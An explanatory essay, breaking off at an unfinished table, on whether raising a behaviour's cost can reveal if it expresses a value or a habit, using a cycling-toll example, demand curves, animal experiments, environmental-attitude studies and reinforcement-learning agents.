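# Raising the cost of a behaviour as a test of whether it expresses a value or a habit

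## What separates a value from a habit, and how could price show it?

Raising the cost of a behaviour is one way to find out whether an agent values something or merely has a habit. A woman who cycles to work every day may do it because she worries about the climate, or because seeing the bicycle in the hall at eight o'clock prompts a routine she has followed for six years. Both explanations predict that she will cycle every morning, so counting her trips cannot show which is right. They can predict different behaviour when circumstances change. If her town replaces its diesel buses with ones that cause lower emissions than cycling, even counting the food a cyclist eats, she has a reason to reconsider only if she cycles for the climate. Researchers face the same uncertainty with laboratory animals, people who are addicted to a drug, and AI agents (software that carries out tasks by itself).

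### Valuing, wanting and acting from habit

A value is a standing evaluation that an agent uses to choose between options and would stand by on reflection. This definition draws on the distinction Gary Watson made in *Free Agency* (1975) between valuing a thing and merely wanting it. A squash player suffering a humiliating defeat may want to smash the racquet into the opponent's face while seeing no merit in doing so, not even a small merit that other considerations outweigh. More often, a person does value the thing but wants it more strongly than that valuation warrants.

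For Watson, whether someone values what they want depends on why they want it. A person may want to eat out of hunger, for nourishment, or because eating is pleasant, and the desire looks the same in each case. A person's values are the principles and ends that they would put forward, when calm and not deceiving themselves, as making for a good and defensible life. Calm matters because a desire can distort judgement while it lasts. Someone who thinks a third drink worthwhile only while craving it has no lasting judgement in its favour.

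Moral language is not a reliable sign of a value either. Watson describes a person who was brought up to be averse to divorce and still recoils from it, despite seeing no justification for staying married. Such a person may call divorce wicked and feel guilty at the thought of it. But the aversion comes only from acculturation, and the person does not, in the relevant sense, value the marriage.

A habit is a learned behaviour that a familiar cue triggers, largely regardless of the current value of its outcome. Kalis and Ometto (2019), in *An Anscombean Perspective on Habitual Action*, give the example of a morning runner who reaches for her running shoes at nine o'clock, although she badly injured her knee the day before. Owens (2017), in *Habitual agency*, argues that many habits are not reflexes. On this account, a person acquires a habit by repeatedly choosing to do something, later does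 it without weighing its merits afresh, and at least sometimes still chooses to do it. Probing a gap in one's teeth with one's tongue does not qualify, because a person can start doing it without ever choosing to.

In one of Owens's examples, Chris arrives at a beach in swimming trunks, finds nearly everyone naked, and has to decide what to do. He thinks "I don't go naked in public" and keeps the trunks on, without asking what good it will do and perhaps without believing that it will do any. This is an intentional act, and Owens considers it free because Chris would not let the habit decide the matter if he judged the habit itself to be worthless.

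Another character, Sarah, tells an author at a party that she had reservations about a chapter of the author's book. She says this from habit and sees nothing to gain by it, yet she regards truthfulness as worth having for its own sake. By the definitions above, she both has a value and acts from a habit. The two are therefore not exclusive, and Owens concedes that habit rarely operates alone. The useful question about a repeated behaviour is which of them keeps it going now, or how much each contributes.

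### Why repetition cannot decide

In everyday speech, a habit is something a person does often. But psychologists mostly define a habit by its cause, as De Houwer (2019) points out in *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research*, and frequency is poor evidence of cause. *Creatures of habit*, a paper on changing clinicians' routines, notes that frequent behaviour need not be habitual, which applies to any agent. A surgeon who checks the patient's name before every operation may be thinking about it each time.

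Knowing how a behaviour began does not help much either. According to *Pro-environmental habits*, habits often begin with a deliberate choice to pursue a goal. The cyclist may have bought the bicycle after reading about carbon budgets, and told everyone so, but now ride it out of routine. A habit can also form without a steady purpose. Owens imagines someone who walks on Monday because the sun is shining, on Tuesday to get away from work and on Wednesday to escape a family row, and who by Friday has a daily walk. None of those reasons need apply the following Monday. Owens contrasts this with a policy, such as resolving to run every lunchtime for one's health. If the runner learns that running is more likely to cause a seizure than to prolong life, it no longer makes sense to carry on as a matter of policy, though it might still make sense to carry on from habit.

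An observer could try to tell a value from a habit by removing the supposed reason for the behaviour and seeing whether it stops. This is roughly what psychologists do in a devaluation test, where they make an outcome worthless and check whether the agent still works for it. If the behaviour changes, the goal was probably at work, but De Houwer cautions that if it continues, the observer may simply have picked the wrong goal. A cyclist who keeps riding after clean new buses are introduced may have been riding all along for the exercise, or for twenty minutes without phone calls.

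### Moving the agent to a new setting

A setting is the place, role, task or instructions in which a behaviour occurs, including the cues that can trigger it. The setting-change test checks whether the behaviour persists when the agent moves to a new setting. For example, the cyclist might spend three months at a branch office in another city, where she has no bicycle in the hall and no familiar route. If she finds a bicycle and rides it to work, her cycling evidently did not depend on the old hallway.

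The reasoning behind the test is respectable. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a paper on whether language models can have anything like character, requires a value-like disposition to influence perception, planning and action across superficial variations, and to persist without immediate approval. But *AgentHabit* (2026) profiles AI agents by the behavioural tendencies that recur across their tasks. It distinguishes this approach from work that describes models by values and traits and, as its title indicates, treats the recurring tendencies as habits. Persistence across tasks is therefore evidence of a value in the first paper and of a habit in the second. The disagreement is partly about words, but it also reflects two basic errors to which the test is open.

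A habit can persist in a new setting if its cues are still present. Kalis and Ometto retell a story about Soviet soldiers who landed in Cuba on a secret mission and, without thinking, marched away in perfect formation. Nearly everything about the setting had changed, and marching now worked against their mission. But the soldiers were still together, and setting off on foot as a group may have been enough to cue the marching. An observer who concluded from its persistence that the soldiers valued marching would have been wrong. Similarly, if a phone alarm at ten to eight prompts the cyclist to ride, it can still prompt her in the other city.

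A value can apply to only one role or domain, so a behaviour that disappears in a new setting may still have expressed a value. A judge who treats everyone alike in court but favours her own children at home may still value impartiality on the bench. She may think, and be ready to argue, that a judge owes people impartiality and a mother does not. Watson allows for conditional values of this kind. People value eating when food appeals to them, but do not think they have reason to eat regardless of what else they want. We would therefore learn little about how they value eating from seeing them decline a meal after dinner.

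Both errors occur because a change of setting alters the cues and the reasons together, and the observer rarely knows which the agent was responding to.

### Raising the price

The price test varies what the agent must give up to keep the behaviour, while changing the setting as little as possible. This price can be money, effort, time, reward or another good. For laboratory rats, the price is lever presses, as *A Review of Behavioral Economic Manipulations Affecting Drug versus Nondrug Choice* explains, and the same logic of demand applies to them as to shoppers.

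Suppose the cyclist's route crosses a bridge, the bus across it is free, and the city starts charging bicycles a daily toll, which changes each month. Her home, job, bicycle and alarm stay the same. Every month has twenty working days. The figures are invented.

| Daily toll | Days cycled | Days by bus | Total paid in the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1 | 20 | 0 | €20 |
| €2 | 18 | 2 | €36 |
| €4 | 10 | 10 | €40 |
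| €8 | 2 | 18 | €16 |
| €10 | 0 | 20 | €0 |

Her break point is the highest price she pays before she stops, here €8. Lambert, Osina and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating contributions of progressive ratio analysis to economic metrics of demand*, record two conventions, the last price at which the agent still earns something and the first at which it earns nothing. Kim, Shawler and Gilroy (2026), in *Application of operant demand in autism and developmental disabilities*, use the second, which would give €10 from the same data. Anyone who compares break points between studies has to check which convention each one uses.

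Her indifference price, at which she keeps the behaviour half the time, is €4. *Characterization of reward and effort mechanisms in apathy* defines a similar measure, the indifference point, as the effort a person would make for a given reward on 50% of the occasions it is offered. The break point can depend on one or two mornings when she persists at the highest prices, while the indifference price depends on the middle of the range, where she wavers.

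Price elasticity is the percentage change in how often a behaviour occurs when its price rises by one per cent. If a 10% rise in price cuts consumption by 20%, the elasticity is −20/10, or −2, to use the example in *An improved demand curve for analysis of food or drug consumption*. For a smooth curve, with Q for the quantity and P for the price, this becomes

E = (dQ/Q) / (dP/P) = (P/Q) × (dQ/dP).

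The toll changes in jumps, and the percentage change over a jump depends on the starting point. Going from €2 to €4 is a rise of 100%, but going from €4 back to €2 is a fall of 50%. The textbook chapter *The Price Elasticity of Demand* gives the usual remedy, which is to divide each change by the average of its two end values. Between €2 and €4, the cyclist's days fall by 8, which is 57% of their average of 14, while the toll rises by €2, which is 67% of its average of €3. The elasticity is therefore about −0.86. Between €4 and €8, the same calculation gives −2.

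A behaviour is inelastic when its elasticity is smaller than one in size, and elastic when it is larger. Her cycling is inelastic up to a toll of €4 and elastic after that. As the last column of the table shows, her total spending rises with the toll while her cycling is inelastic and falls once it turns elastic. "Inelastic" therefore describes a behaviour over a range of prices, not a permanent property of the cyclist or of cycling.

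The elasticity also depends on which behaviour the observer counts. Between €2 and €4, her days on the bus rise from 2 to 10, an elasticity of +2. Her cycling is inelastic over the same mornings, but her bus use is elastic, because a given change is a large percentage of a rare behaviour and a small percentage of a common one. Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026) estimate both elasticities for this reason in *HarvestBench*, a benchmark in which AI models can spend fuel to steer a tractor round animals.

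### From how much to why

What an observer reads directly off the table is how much the cyclist gives up, in euros, to go on cycling when a free bus is available. That is already more than repetition could show, and she did not have to leave her usual surroundings to show it. (A toll notice is a small change to the surroundings in its own right, and might jolt a habitual cyclist into thinking about the journey, much as the naked bathers jolted Chris.)

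We have to infer why she gives it up. Watson separates how strongly a person wants something, measured by what the want gets them to do, from how highly they rank it. A price measures roughly the strength of the want. Two cyclists could produce identical tables, one because she cares about the climate and the other because she reaches for her helmet before she thinks of the toll. Watson expected that it would not be easy to distinguish valuing from wanting "in behavioral terms", and how much an agent pays is also behaviour.

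Even a very high price may not show whether a behaviour expresses a value or a habit. On Owens's account, habits can keep some considerations out of deliberation altogether. A truthful person does not seriously consider lying to get promoted, though grave enough consequences will make her think. A habit may therefore survive a moderate price because the agent never weighs it. Owens also remarks that if the law punished wearing clothes on a nudist beach with death, keeping one's trunks on from habit would seem compulsive. Behaviour that persists at an extreme price may thus express compulsion rather than a value or a habit, since an addict who hates the drug may still give up a great deal for it. To infer a person's reason from the price they accept, an observer needs a further premise about how a value ought to respond as the price rises, and the definitions do not supply one.

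## Should a value resist rising cost or respond to it?

One of the cyclist's colleagues also rides to work across the bridge. He does so on all twenty working days of the month, whether the toll is €1 or €8. An observer might conclude that he has a value:

1. Someone who values what a behaviour achieves has a reason to continue that a higher price does not remove.
2. Someone without that value continues only for smaller benefits, such as convenience, which a rising price soon outweighs.
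3. The colleague rides as often at €8 as at €1.
4. So he probably values what his cycling achieves.

Research on animal learning suggests the opposite conclusion:

1. Someone who acts for the sake of an outcome compares its worth with its cost, and acts less often as the cost rises.
2. Someone who acts from habit responds to a cue, with little regard to what the outcome is now worth.
3. The colleague rides as often at €8 as at €1.
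4. So he probably rides from habit.

As the toll rises from €1 to €8, people who lack the value may keep riding because they never think about the toll, and people who hold it may keep riding because they would pay €50. Continuing to ride is therefore not enough to show either a value or a habit. Suppose that nine in ten committed environmentalists would keep riding at €8, and so would nine in ten habitual riders. Seeing the colleague do so then doesn't change the odds between the two explanations, though it makes it unlikely that he rides only to save a few minutes.

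The argument that a behaviour is a habit if it persists as its cost rises also draws on devaluation tests, which lower the value of the outcome but don't change the cost of the behaviour. It assumes that habits are as insensitive to cost as they are to the value of the outcome.

### Helping across a desert

Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, treat persistence as a sign of value. They propose that an agent acting for a moral reason should be less sensitive to rising cost than an agent doing the same thing for another reason. In their example, a person might volunteer at a charity to help the community or to impress a date. An observer could send the date to work elsewhere, or lengthen the shifts, and see whether the volunteer stays.

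Mao and colleagues suggest that a volunteer who stays after his date has left seems morally motivated, because his behaviour has survived devaluation. Yet they also cite the finding that purposive actions stop after devaluation and habits do not. The two claims are compatible if the observer has removed the wrong goal, which De Houwer warned can happen. The date has gone, but the community still gets help. To find out whether the volunteer is now working from habit, we would have to remove that benefit too, for instance by revealing that the charity throws away the food parcels he packs.

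The experiment used small reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring reward. Two of them, one tall and one short, gather fruit in a simulated two-dimensional world. The tall agent can pick from trees and shrubs and digest any fruit, but cannot tell red fruit from yellow. The short agent can see the colours but digests only yellow fruit. It cannot reach into trees, and it succeeds in only 30% of its attempts to pick from shrubs. Mao and colleagues count it as helping when the short agent tries and fails to take a yellow fruit, the tall agent picks that fruit and drops it, and the short agent then eats it.

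The tall agent can live on red fruit alone. To help, it has to cross a strip of desert that separates the red fruit from the yellow, and it finds nothing to eat on the way. The researchers varied the size of the desert from 0, where the two kinds of fruit grow together, to 20.

They gave the tall agent a reason to help by changing its reward to

r′ = r − β × max(T − S, 0).

Here r is the reward the tall agent gets from eating, and T and S are running totals of the tall and short agents' rewards, in which older rewards gradually count for less. The tall agent loses reward whenever its total is higher than the short agent's, and the weight β sets how much. If T is 10 and S is 2, the tall agent loses 6 points with a β of 0.75 and 2 points with a β of 0.25. Mao and colleagues trained three tall agents, A, B and C, with weights of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25.

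The agents trained with deserts of size 0 and every odd size from 1 to 15. The researchers then stopped learning from reward and tested the agents at even sizes from 0 to 20, so the largest deserts were wider than any in training. Agent A consistently helped more than Agent B as the desert widened, and Agent C stopped helping altogether.

This experiment has the advantage that the researchers set the agents' motives themselves. Nobody knows how much the cyclist cares about the climate, but the weight β is known, and agents with a higher β helped more. However, there was only one agent for each weight, so luck in training may account for part of the difference. Helping more at every cost also does not necessarily mean being less sensitive to cost. If one agent's helping falls from 40 acts to 20 as the cost rises, and another's falls from 20 to 10, the first helps more at both costs, but both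 have halved their help.

Mao and colleagues also recognise that an agent may persist in helping simply because it persists in everything. They therefore require two things before calling one agent's behaviour more moral than another's: the first agent must resist cost more than the second in a morally relevant behaviour, and it must still adjust sensibly to cost in a morally neutral one. They tested only the resistance, and say they "cannot conclude anything yet" about the agents' moral cognition. They doubt that the agents would behave differently if the short agent were removed, leaving nobody to help. The study is best read as an early design for this kind of test, tried out on small networks in a single game.

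The neutral behaviour in this design is a control that does not express the value in question and is tested at the same prices. For the cyclist's colleague, it could be the coffee he buys every morning from a kiosk. Suppose he gives up the coffee when its price rises by €3, but goes on cycling at a toll of €8. He evidently responds to prices, so we can set aside general inflexibility as an explanation for his cycling.

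We cannot yet rule out a habit specific to cycling. If he has cycled for six years and bought the coffee for two weeks, the cycling may last longer because it is more ingrained. A control behaviour should therefore be about as frequent and well practised as the behaviour being tested. The same applies to the tall agents, which had practised helping throughout their training.

### Measuring an attitude by the costs a person overcomes

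The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed in the 1960s that costs could be used to measure attitudes. An attitude here is a lasting evaluation of something, such as environmental protection. It is close to a value, although the measure does not test whether the person would stand by it on reflection. *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model* (Kaiser and Wilson, 2019) describes how Florian Kaiser and colleagues revived the idea, and compares the measure to a mathematics test that runs from addition to integration. Saying that people cause climate change is easy, recycling cardboard takes some effort, and giving up meat or a car takes much more. The further up this scale a person goes, the stronger their attitude.

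Campbell's version was strict, in that anyone who did a demanding thing had to do all the easier ones too. Kaiser's version uses the Rasch model, which deals in probabilities and leaves room for exceptions. If P is the probability that a person does something, θ the strength of the person's attitude and δ the cost of the behaviour, then

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − δ.

When attitude and cost are equal, the probability of the behaviour is 50%, which corresponds to the indifference price. When the attitude is one unit stronger than the cost, it is 73%.

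Campbell himself raised the obvious objection that this reasoning is circular. If we infer from people's cycling that they care about the environment, we cannot then explain their cycling by saying that they care. Kaiser and Wilson reply that researchers can measure the attitude with one set of responses and use it to predict another. They tried this on data from a survey about the 1984 US presidential election, in which 2,257 people answered 44 questions about their opinions of, and feelings towards, Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale. A single attitude score based on those answers accounted for about 72% of the variation in how people later said they had voted.

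This answers the charge of circularity, but it hardly tests the role of cost. All 44 items were verbal, and Kaiser and Wilson did not rank them by cost beforehand, as the approach normally requires. Voting for Reagan also took about as much effort as voting for Mondale.

The more useful feature of Campbell's approach for telling values from habits is that it covers many behaviours that share a goal. A routine could explain why someone cycles to work, but it is less likely to explain why the same person also votes for green parties, avoids meat and has never owned a car.

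Kaiser and Wilson also expect people to pursue a goal by the less demanding of the available means. This counts against treating persistence in any one behaviour as the mark of a value. If a free bus is as clean as a bicycle, someone who cares only about the climate should take the bus when the toll goes up. The colleague who pays €8 to keep cycling must have some other reason or be acting out of habit.

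### Do attitudes matter only when acting is cheap?

The low-cost hypothesis casts further doubt on using high prices to reveal values. Under this hypothesis, which Diekmann and Preisendörfer (2003) set out in *Green and Greenback*, environmental concern affects behaviour less as the behaviour becomes more costly, so it matters mainly where acting is cheap and convenient. They found support for this in a survey of 2,307 people in Germany. In an online experiment with real money, Farjam, Nikolaychuk and Bravo (2019) found that environmental attitudes affected behaviour only when the cost was low. If this is generally true, people with and without a value will behave much alike at high prices, so an observer should look for the difference at low prices.

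Some evidence points the other way. Best and Kneip (2011), in *The impact of attitudes and behavioral costs on environmental behavior*, studied households that switched from carrying their recycling to a collection point to having it collected from the kerb. Concern for the environment helped sustain recycling when people had to carry it, but made no difference when it was collected from the kerb.

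Keuschnigg and Kratz (2017), in *Thou Shalt Recycle*, try to defend the low-cost hypothesis by limiting it to behaviours that social norms do not strongly support. They surveyed residents of Munich, where people take both plastics and glass to neighbourhood containers, and measured cost by the walking distance to the nearest container. About 82% of respondents said they always recycled glass, but only 48% said they always recycled plastics. In a separate survey, students thought that other people cared more about recycling glass than plastics. Keuschnigg and Kratz argue that where a norm is strong, even unconcerned people will recycle if the container is near, and concerned people will still recycle when it is far away.

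They conclude that the low-cost hypothesis holds for plastics but not for glass. The evidence for this is thin. Their estimates of how distance changes the effect of concern have opposite signs for the two materials, but each is smaller than its standard error, so both could easily be due to chance. The argument about norms is still useful to anyone who raises the cost of a behaviour to test whether it expresses a value. If neighbours disapprove of people who throw glass in the ordinary bin, people may keep recycling it to avoid that disapproval.

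The Rasch model suggests a simpler way to reconcile the findings. Take one person with an attitude of 1 and another with an attitude of −1, and give both of them an easy, a middling and a hard thing to do:

| Cost | Stronger attitude | Weaker attitude | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 (easy) | 99% | 95% | 4 points |
| 0 (middling) | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| 4 (hard) | 5% | 1% | 4 points |

Attitudes show in behaviour only at middling costs, because almost everyone does what is easy and almost no one does what is hard. *The Attitude-Behavior Relationship* (Kaiser and Schultz, 2009) tests three possible relationships, including a quadratic one, which allows for such a peak. A study that compares low and middling costs will find that attitudes matter more as the cost rises, while one that compares middling and high costs will find that they matter less. A test that raises the cost of a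 behaviour therefore needs to cover a wide range of costs.

The way researchers define the effect of an attitude matters as well. Thiel (2020), in *Die Low-Cost-Hypothese*, tests a model from economics in which the amount of a behaviour is

x = αm / p,

where α is the strength of the attitude, m is income and p is the price. With an income of €100 and a price of €1, a person with an α of 0.3 acts 30 times and a person with an α of 0.1 acts 10 times. At €2, they act 15 times and 5 times. The gap between them has shrunk from 20 to 10, as the low-cost hypothesis predicts, but both have cut back by half. In this model the price elasticity is −1 for everybody, and a stronger value shows only in how much a person does at each price.

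Thiel asked residents of Munich and nearby towns to rate hypothetical city tolls of €1 to €10 a day. In the conventional test, the low-cost hypothesis is supported if environmental concern has less effect at higher tolls, and Thiel found no such decline. Thiel nevertheless reports support for the hypothesis, because concern raised approval and higher tolls lowered it, as the economic model implies. That standard is lenient, because the model also implies that a 1% rise in the toll should cut approval by 1%, and the estimated fall was about 0.08%. Respondents were also rating proposals, not paying tolls. The result leaves open whether people with stronger values are less sensitive to price or do more at every price.

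Neumann and Mehlkop (2016) note in *Pro-Environmental Behavior in High Cost Situations* that, according to one family of psychological theories, people with strong convictions may act on them automatically and disregard the cost. The colleague may ignore the toll because he decided long ago to cycle for the climate and has not reconsidered since. His flat response would then come from a value that works through a habit, a possibility that neither of the opening arguments allows for.

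### Which costs should a value yield to?

We learn more from raising a price if we also vary what the behaviour achieves. Wyss, Knoch and Berger (2021), in *When and how pro-environmental attitudes turn into behavior*, did both. Their 1,536 participants each made 25 choices between a cash bonus that came with carbon emissions and no bonus with no emissions. For most participants, the bonus ranged from 20 cents to a dollar, and the emissions from nothing to 19.85 pounds of carbon dioxide. One choice, drawn at random, took effect. The researchers made the emissions real by buying and retiring European emission certificates according to what participants chose.

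Environmental attitudes predicted who would give up the bonus, whatever its size, but they did so less well as the bonus grew and much better as the emissions it caused grew. The estimates imply that one extra point on a five-point attitude scale multiplied the odds of refusing the bonus by about 1.35 when it caused no emissions, and by about four when emissions were highest.

The choices without emissions serve as a control, because turning down 60 cents in those cases does nothing for the climate. Once the researchers allowed for age, politics and other characteristics, attitudes had no clear effect on those choices. Neither general indifference to small sums nor a habit of refusing can explain this pattern, since participants decided according to what their choice would do.

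Among participants with strong environmental attitudes, those with high self-control gave up the bonus in an estimated 41% of choices, compared with 30% for those with low self-control. Someone who takes the money may therefore still hold the value but have given in to temptation. Watson described this difference between valuing something and wanting it.

These results support the prediction that a behaviour expressing a value should decline as its cost rises, but more slowly than a comparable control behaviour. The exception is when the person refuses to trade the value for money at all. The behaviour should also decline more in response to some costs than to others of the same size, depending on what the person values.

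If the colleague cycles for the climate, an €8 toll should deter him less when the city spends it on solar panels than when it spends it on a car park. If he cycles from habit and never thinks about what his cycling achieves, how the city spends the toll should make no difference to him. Even if he cycles for the climate, he might leave the bicycle at home on a day with no toll because cycling would make him late for his daughter's school play.

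## What do choices at different prices measure?

To find that cycling declines more slowly than coffee buying as prices rise, an observer has to measure both declines. Most methods for this come from laboratories where rats press levers for food. They yield several measures, which can give conflicting results.

### Progressive ratios and demand curves

A progressive-ratio schedule increases the work required after every reward. Minnaard, Luijendijk and colleagues (2022), in *Increased elasticity of sucrose demand during hyperdopaminergic states in rats*, trained rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The number of presses required for each successive pellet was 1, 2, 4, 6, 9, 12, 15, 20, 25 and so on upward. A session ended when a rat went 30 minutes without earning a pellet. The rat's break point was the largest number of presses it completed for a single pellet.

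A demand curve shows how much an animal consumes at each of several prices. To draw one, Minnaard and colleagues let the same rats work for eight minutes at each of five prices, raising the price from 5 presses per pellet to 80. Rats get less hungry as they eat, so they might press less at the highest price only because it came last. The researchers therefore also ran the prices in descending order.

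They then fitted the exponential demand equation of Hursh and Silberberg, which researchers also use for drugs:

log Q = log Q₀ + k × (e^(−α × Q₀ × C) − 1)

Q is the number of rewards the animal takes, and C is the price of each, here in lever presses. Q₀ is the number it would take at a price of zero. The constant k sets the range of the curve in powers of ten, so if k is 2, consumption cannot fall below a hundredth of Q₀. The rate constant α sets how fast consumption falls as the price rises. The logarithms are to base 10, and e is about 2.718.

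The exponent multiplies C by Q₀ because Q₀ × C is the work an animal would have to do to keep consuming as much as it did when the good was free. This lets researchers compare α between two goods even if animals consume much more of one than the other. Hursh and Silberberg describe a good with a low α as having a high "essential value".

Suppose that a rat would take 40 free pellets, that k is 2 and that α is 0.0005. Differentiating the equation gives an elasticity of about −2.3 × k × α × Q₀ × C × e^(−α × Q₀ × C), and hence these figures:

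| Presses per pellet | Pellets taken | Total presses | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26 | 129 | −0.4 |
| 15 | 12 | 182 | −1.0 |
| 30 | 5 | 150 | −1.5 |

The rat works hardest at about 15 presses per pellet. Behavioural economists call this price P_max, the point where demand turns from inelastic to elastic. The elasticity more than triples between the first row and the last, although α stays the same. Elasticity and α are easy to confuse because many papers, including one by Minnaard and colleagues, call α "demand elasticity".

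The main experiment used a virus and a drug to activate dopamine neurons in the rats' midbrains. The treated rats had higher break points, which suggests they wanted sucrose more. But they also had a higher α and took fewer pellets at every price from 5 to 80 presses, which suggests they wanted it less. The estimate of how much each would take for free did not clearly change.

Minnaard and colleagues conclude that dopamine affects separate components of the willingness to work for a reward. The procedures may also explain part of the conflict. A slow but persistent rat can reach a high break point because it has half an hour to earn each pellet, but it will not earn many pellets in eight minutes. In either case, anyone who used only one method would have reached a confident conclusion that the other method contradicted.

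### What mink will push for

The same measures can compare very different kinds of goods. Mink on fur farms live in wire cages with a nest box, food and drinking water. Opponents of fur farming argue that the animals suffer because they cannot swim or explore. Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001) tested this in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink* by making mink work for access to what the cages lack.

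The manuscript *The welfare of fur-farmed mink* describes an experiment in which researchers housed eight male and eight female mink separately, each in a farm cage connected to seven compartments. One led to a pool of water 20 centimetres deep. Others held a box of hay to nest in, a raised platform, a plastic tunnel, toys such as tennis balls, and a changing supply of novelties such as traffic cones. The seventh was empty. To enter any compartment, a mink had to push open a one-way door. The researchers varied the weight added to the doors from 0 to 1.25 kilograms, keeping each weight in place for a week.

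They calculated four measures for every compartment:

- the price elasticity of visits;
- the highest weight the mink pushed, which economists call the reservation price and which corresponds to the break point;
- the total weight pushed over the six weeks;
- the consumer surplus, meaning the area under the demand curve, which estimates how much more the mink would have paid than they had to.

The pool came first on all four measures. According to Science News' *Consumer survey*, the mink pushed 17% more weight in total for the pool than for the hay, their second choice.

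The researchers then shut 14 of the mink out of one resource at a time for 24 hours and measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in their urine. Cortisol rose by 34% when the mink could not reach the pool and by 50% when they had no food, but did not rise when they lost the hay or the empty compartment. Mason and colleagues report no significant difference between the two increases. However, the manuscript gives a t statistic of 2.47 for 14 animals, which would usually be significant, so either the statistic or the reported lack of significance is probably a mistake.

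Cortisol also rises with activity, and the mink whose cortisol rose most without the pool were the ones that became more active. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a European review from 2025, lists activity among several reasons to interpret cortisol cautiously. The result still matters because a measure other than door-pushing ranked the pool well above the hay.

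The empty compartment served as a control behaviour. Its door was weighted in the same way, so a general readiness to push doors cannot explain why the mink pushed heavier weights to reach the pool. An old routine cannot explain it either, because the mink had lived since birth on farms without pools. They could have formed a habit of visiting the pool during the experiment, which did not test for this. As far as anyone knows, mink also cannot reflect on their desires and stand by them. The door weights therefore measure how strongly the mink wanted to swim, which is enough for judging a cage but not for showing that they valued swimming in the sense defined here.

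Counting visits can mislead, because a mink that makes five ten-minute visits instead of ten five-minute visits has halved its visits but spent just as long in the water. *Measuring behavioural priorities in captive animals* therefore recommends using the maximum price, which is less affected than elasticity by changes in how often and how long an animal visits.

### What else affects elasticity

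Elasticity is also a weak measure of how much an agent cares because it depends on the available alternatives. The cyclist gives up half her cycling at a toll of €4 because the bus is free. If the bus drivers went on strike and the only alternative were a two-hour walk, she might cycle every day at €8 without caring any more about the climate than before.

*A Review of Behavioral Economic Manipulations Affecting Drug versus Nondrug Choice* describes an experiment in which Beasley and colleagues gave rats a limited number of lever presses to divide between a drug and short breaks from the threat of electric shock. Rats offered heroin shifted towards whichever option's price in presses fell relative to the other. Rats offered cocaine kept taking the two in much the same proportions, even when the relative price changed fourfold, so they spent more of their presses on whichever rose in price.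 The breaks were the same in both groups, so whether rats gave them up as their price rose depended on the drug offered with them. Heroin could partly replace a break, perhaps because both bring relief, whereas cocaine and breaks were worth more together.

Choices also depend on budgets. In another experiment in that review, baboons could choose either food or heroin every two minutes, and took about 80 portions of each in a day. When they could choose only every 12 minutes, they gave up much of the heroin and little of the food. Each portion still took one choice, but the baboons had fewer choices to make. By the same reasoning, we learn more about a hospital cleaner who pays an €8 toll than about a surgeon who does.

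An animal may also stop working for a reward that it can get free later. Rats that had access to saccharin after each session became more sensitive to its price during the session. Free cocaine or heroin afterwards had no such effect on demand for those drugs, and the reason is unclear. Similarly, a cyclist who rides for exercise may readily give up cycling to work on weekdays if she can ride in the hills on Saturday.

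The starting price also affects elasticity. In Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough's *Using economic techniques to assess what animals value*, elasticity depended partly on how hard a resource already was for the mink to reach before the researchers added weights. Suppose the cyclist's journey costs her €9 in time and effort on top of the toll, and she cycles 10% less when the toll rises from €1 to €2. Her elasticity is −0.1 when measured against the toll, which has doubled, so she seems almost indifferent to price. But it is −1 when measured against the full cost of the journey, which has risen from €10 to €11.

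Which of two goods an animal prefers can depend on what the observer counts. When Schwartz and colleagues required rats to press a lever once for either heroin or saccharin, the rats chose heroin about 30% of the time. When saccharin required 32 presses, they chose heroin about 70% of the time, so their preference seems to have reversed. But the share of their presses that went to saccharin rose from about 70% to over 90%, so by that measure their preference for saccharin grew stronger.

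An agent can pay almost anything for something it does not value for its own sake. People with type 1 diabetes keep buying insulin as its price rises, for as long as they can afford it, because nothing can replace it and they would die without it. They may hate the injections and would gladly stop if there were a cure. Their inelastic demand reflects how much they value being alive. A person who keeps up a behaviour as its price rises may likewise value only something that depends on the behaviour.

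### Two agents who cannot be told apart

An ideal experiment might deal with all of this, by fixing the alternatives, the budget and the starting price. It would still face a more basic difficulty, which a simple model can illustrate. The model is a device for reasoning and does not come from data. Let the probability that an agent keeps a behaviour be

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b(v − c) + h))).

Here v is the behaviour's value to the agent compared with the alternative, and c is its price in the same units. The sensitivity b sets how strongly the difference between v and c affects the choice. The habit strength h is a push towards the behaviour that doesn't depend on value or price. When b is 1 and h is 0, this is the Rasch model with value in place of attitude.

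The agent keeps the behaviour half the time when b(v − c) + h is zero. Solving for c gives the indifference price:

c = v + h/b.

For the elasticity, we need the slope of P as the price rises, which is −bP(1 − P). Multiplying this by c/P gives

E = −bc(1 − P).

Suppose two agents both have a b of 1. Agent A values the behaviour at 4 and has no habit. Agent B values it at 1 and has a habit of strength 3.

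| Price | b(v − c) + h for A | b(v − c) + h for B | P for both | Elasticity for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (4 − 2) + 0 = 2 | (1 − 2) + 3 = 2 | 0.88 | −0.2 |
| 4 | (4 − 4) + 0 = 0 | (1 − 4) + 3 = 0 | 0.50 | −2.0 |
| 6 | (4 − 6) + 0 = −2 | (1 − 6) + 3 = −2 | 0.12 | −5.3 |

The two agents also behave alike at every other price, because when b is 1, their choices depend only on the sum of v and h. More prices, or more observations at each price, would let the observer draw the curve more accurately. But the observer can work out only b from the curve's steepness and v + h/b from its midpoint, which is not enough to find v and h separately.

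A third agent, with a value of −1 and a habit of 5, would produce the same table. This agent would be better off without the behaviour even at a price of 0, yet it keeps the behaviour 88% of the time at a price of 2. Its indifference price of 4 is entirely due to habit.

### Two ways to separate them

The agents' indifference prices will differ if something changes b, the weight of the payoffs, without changing the habit. Suppose b rises from 1 to 3. Agent A's indifference price stays at 4, because A has no habit. Agent B's falls from 1 + 3/1 = 4 to 1 + 3/3 = 2, because B's habit is as strong as before but now offsets one unit of price instead of three.

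The other way is to remove the cue that triggers the habit. This reduces h to 0 and leaves b at 1. A's indifference price is again 4, and B's falls to 1, which is what the behaviour is worth to B.

| Condition | A's indifference price | B's indifference price | A's P at a price of 3 | B's P at a price of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
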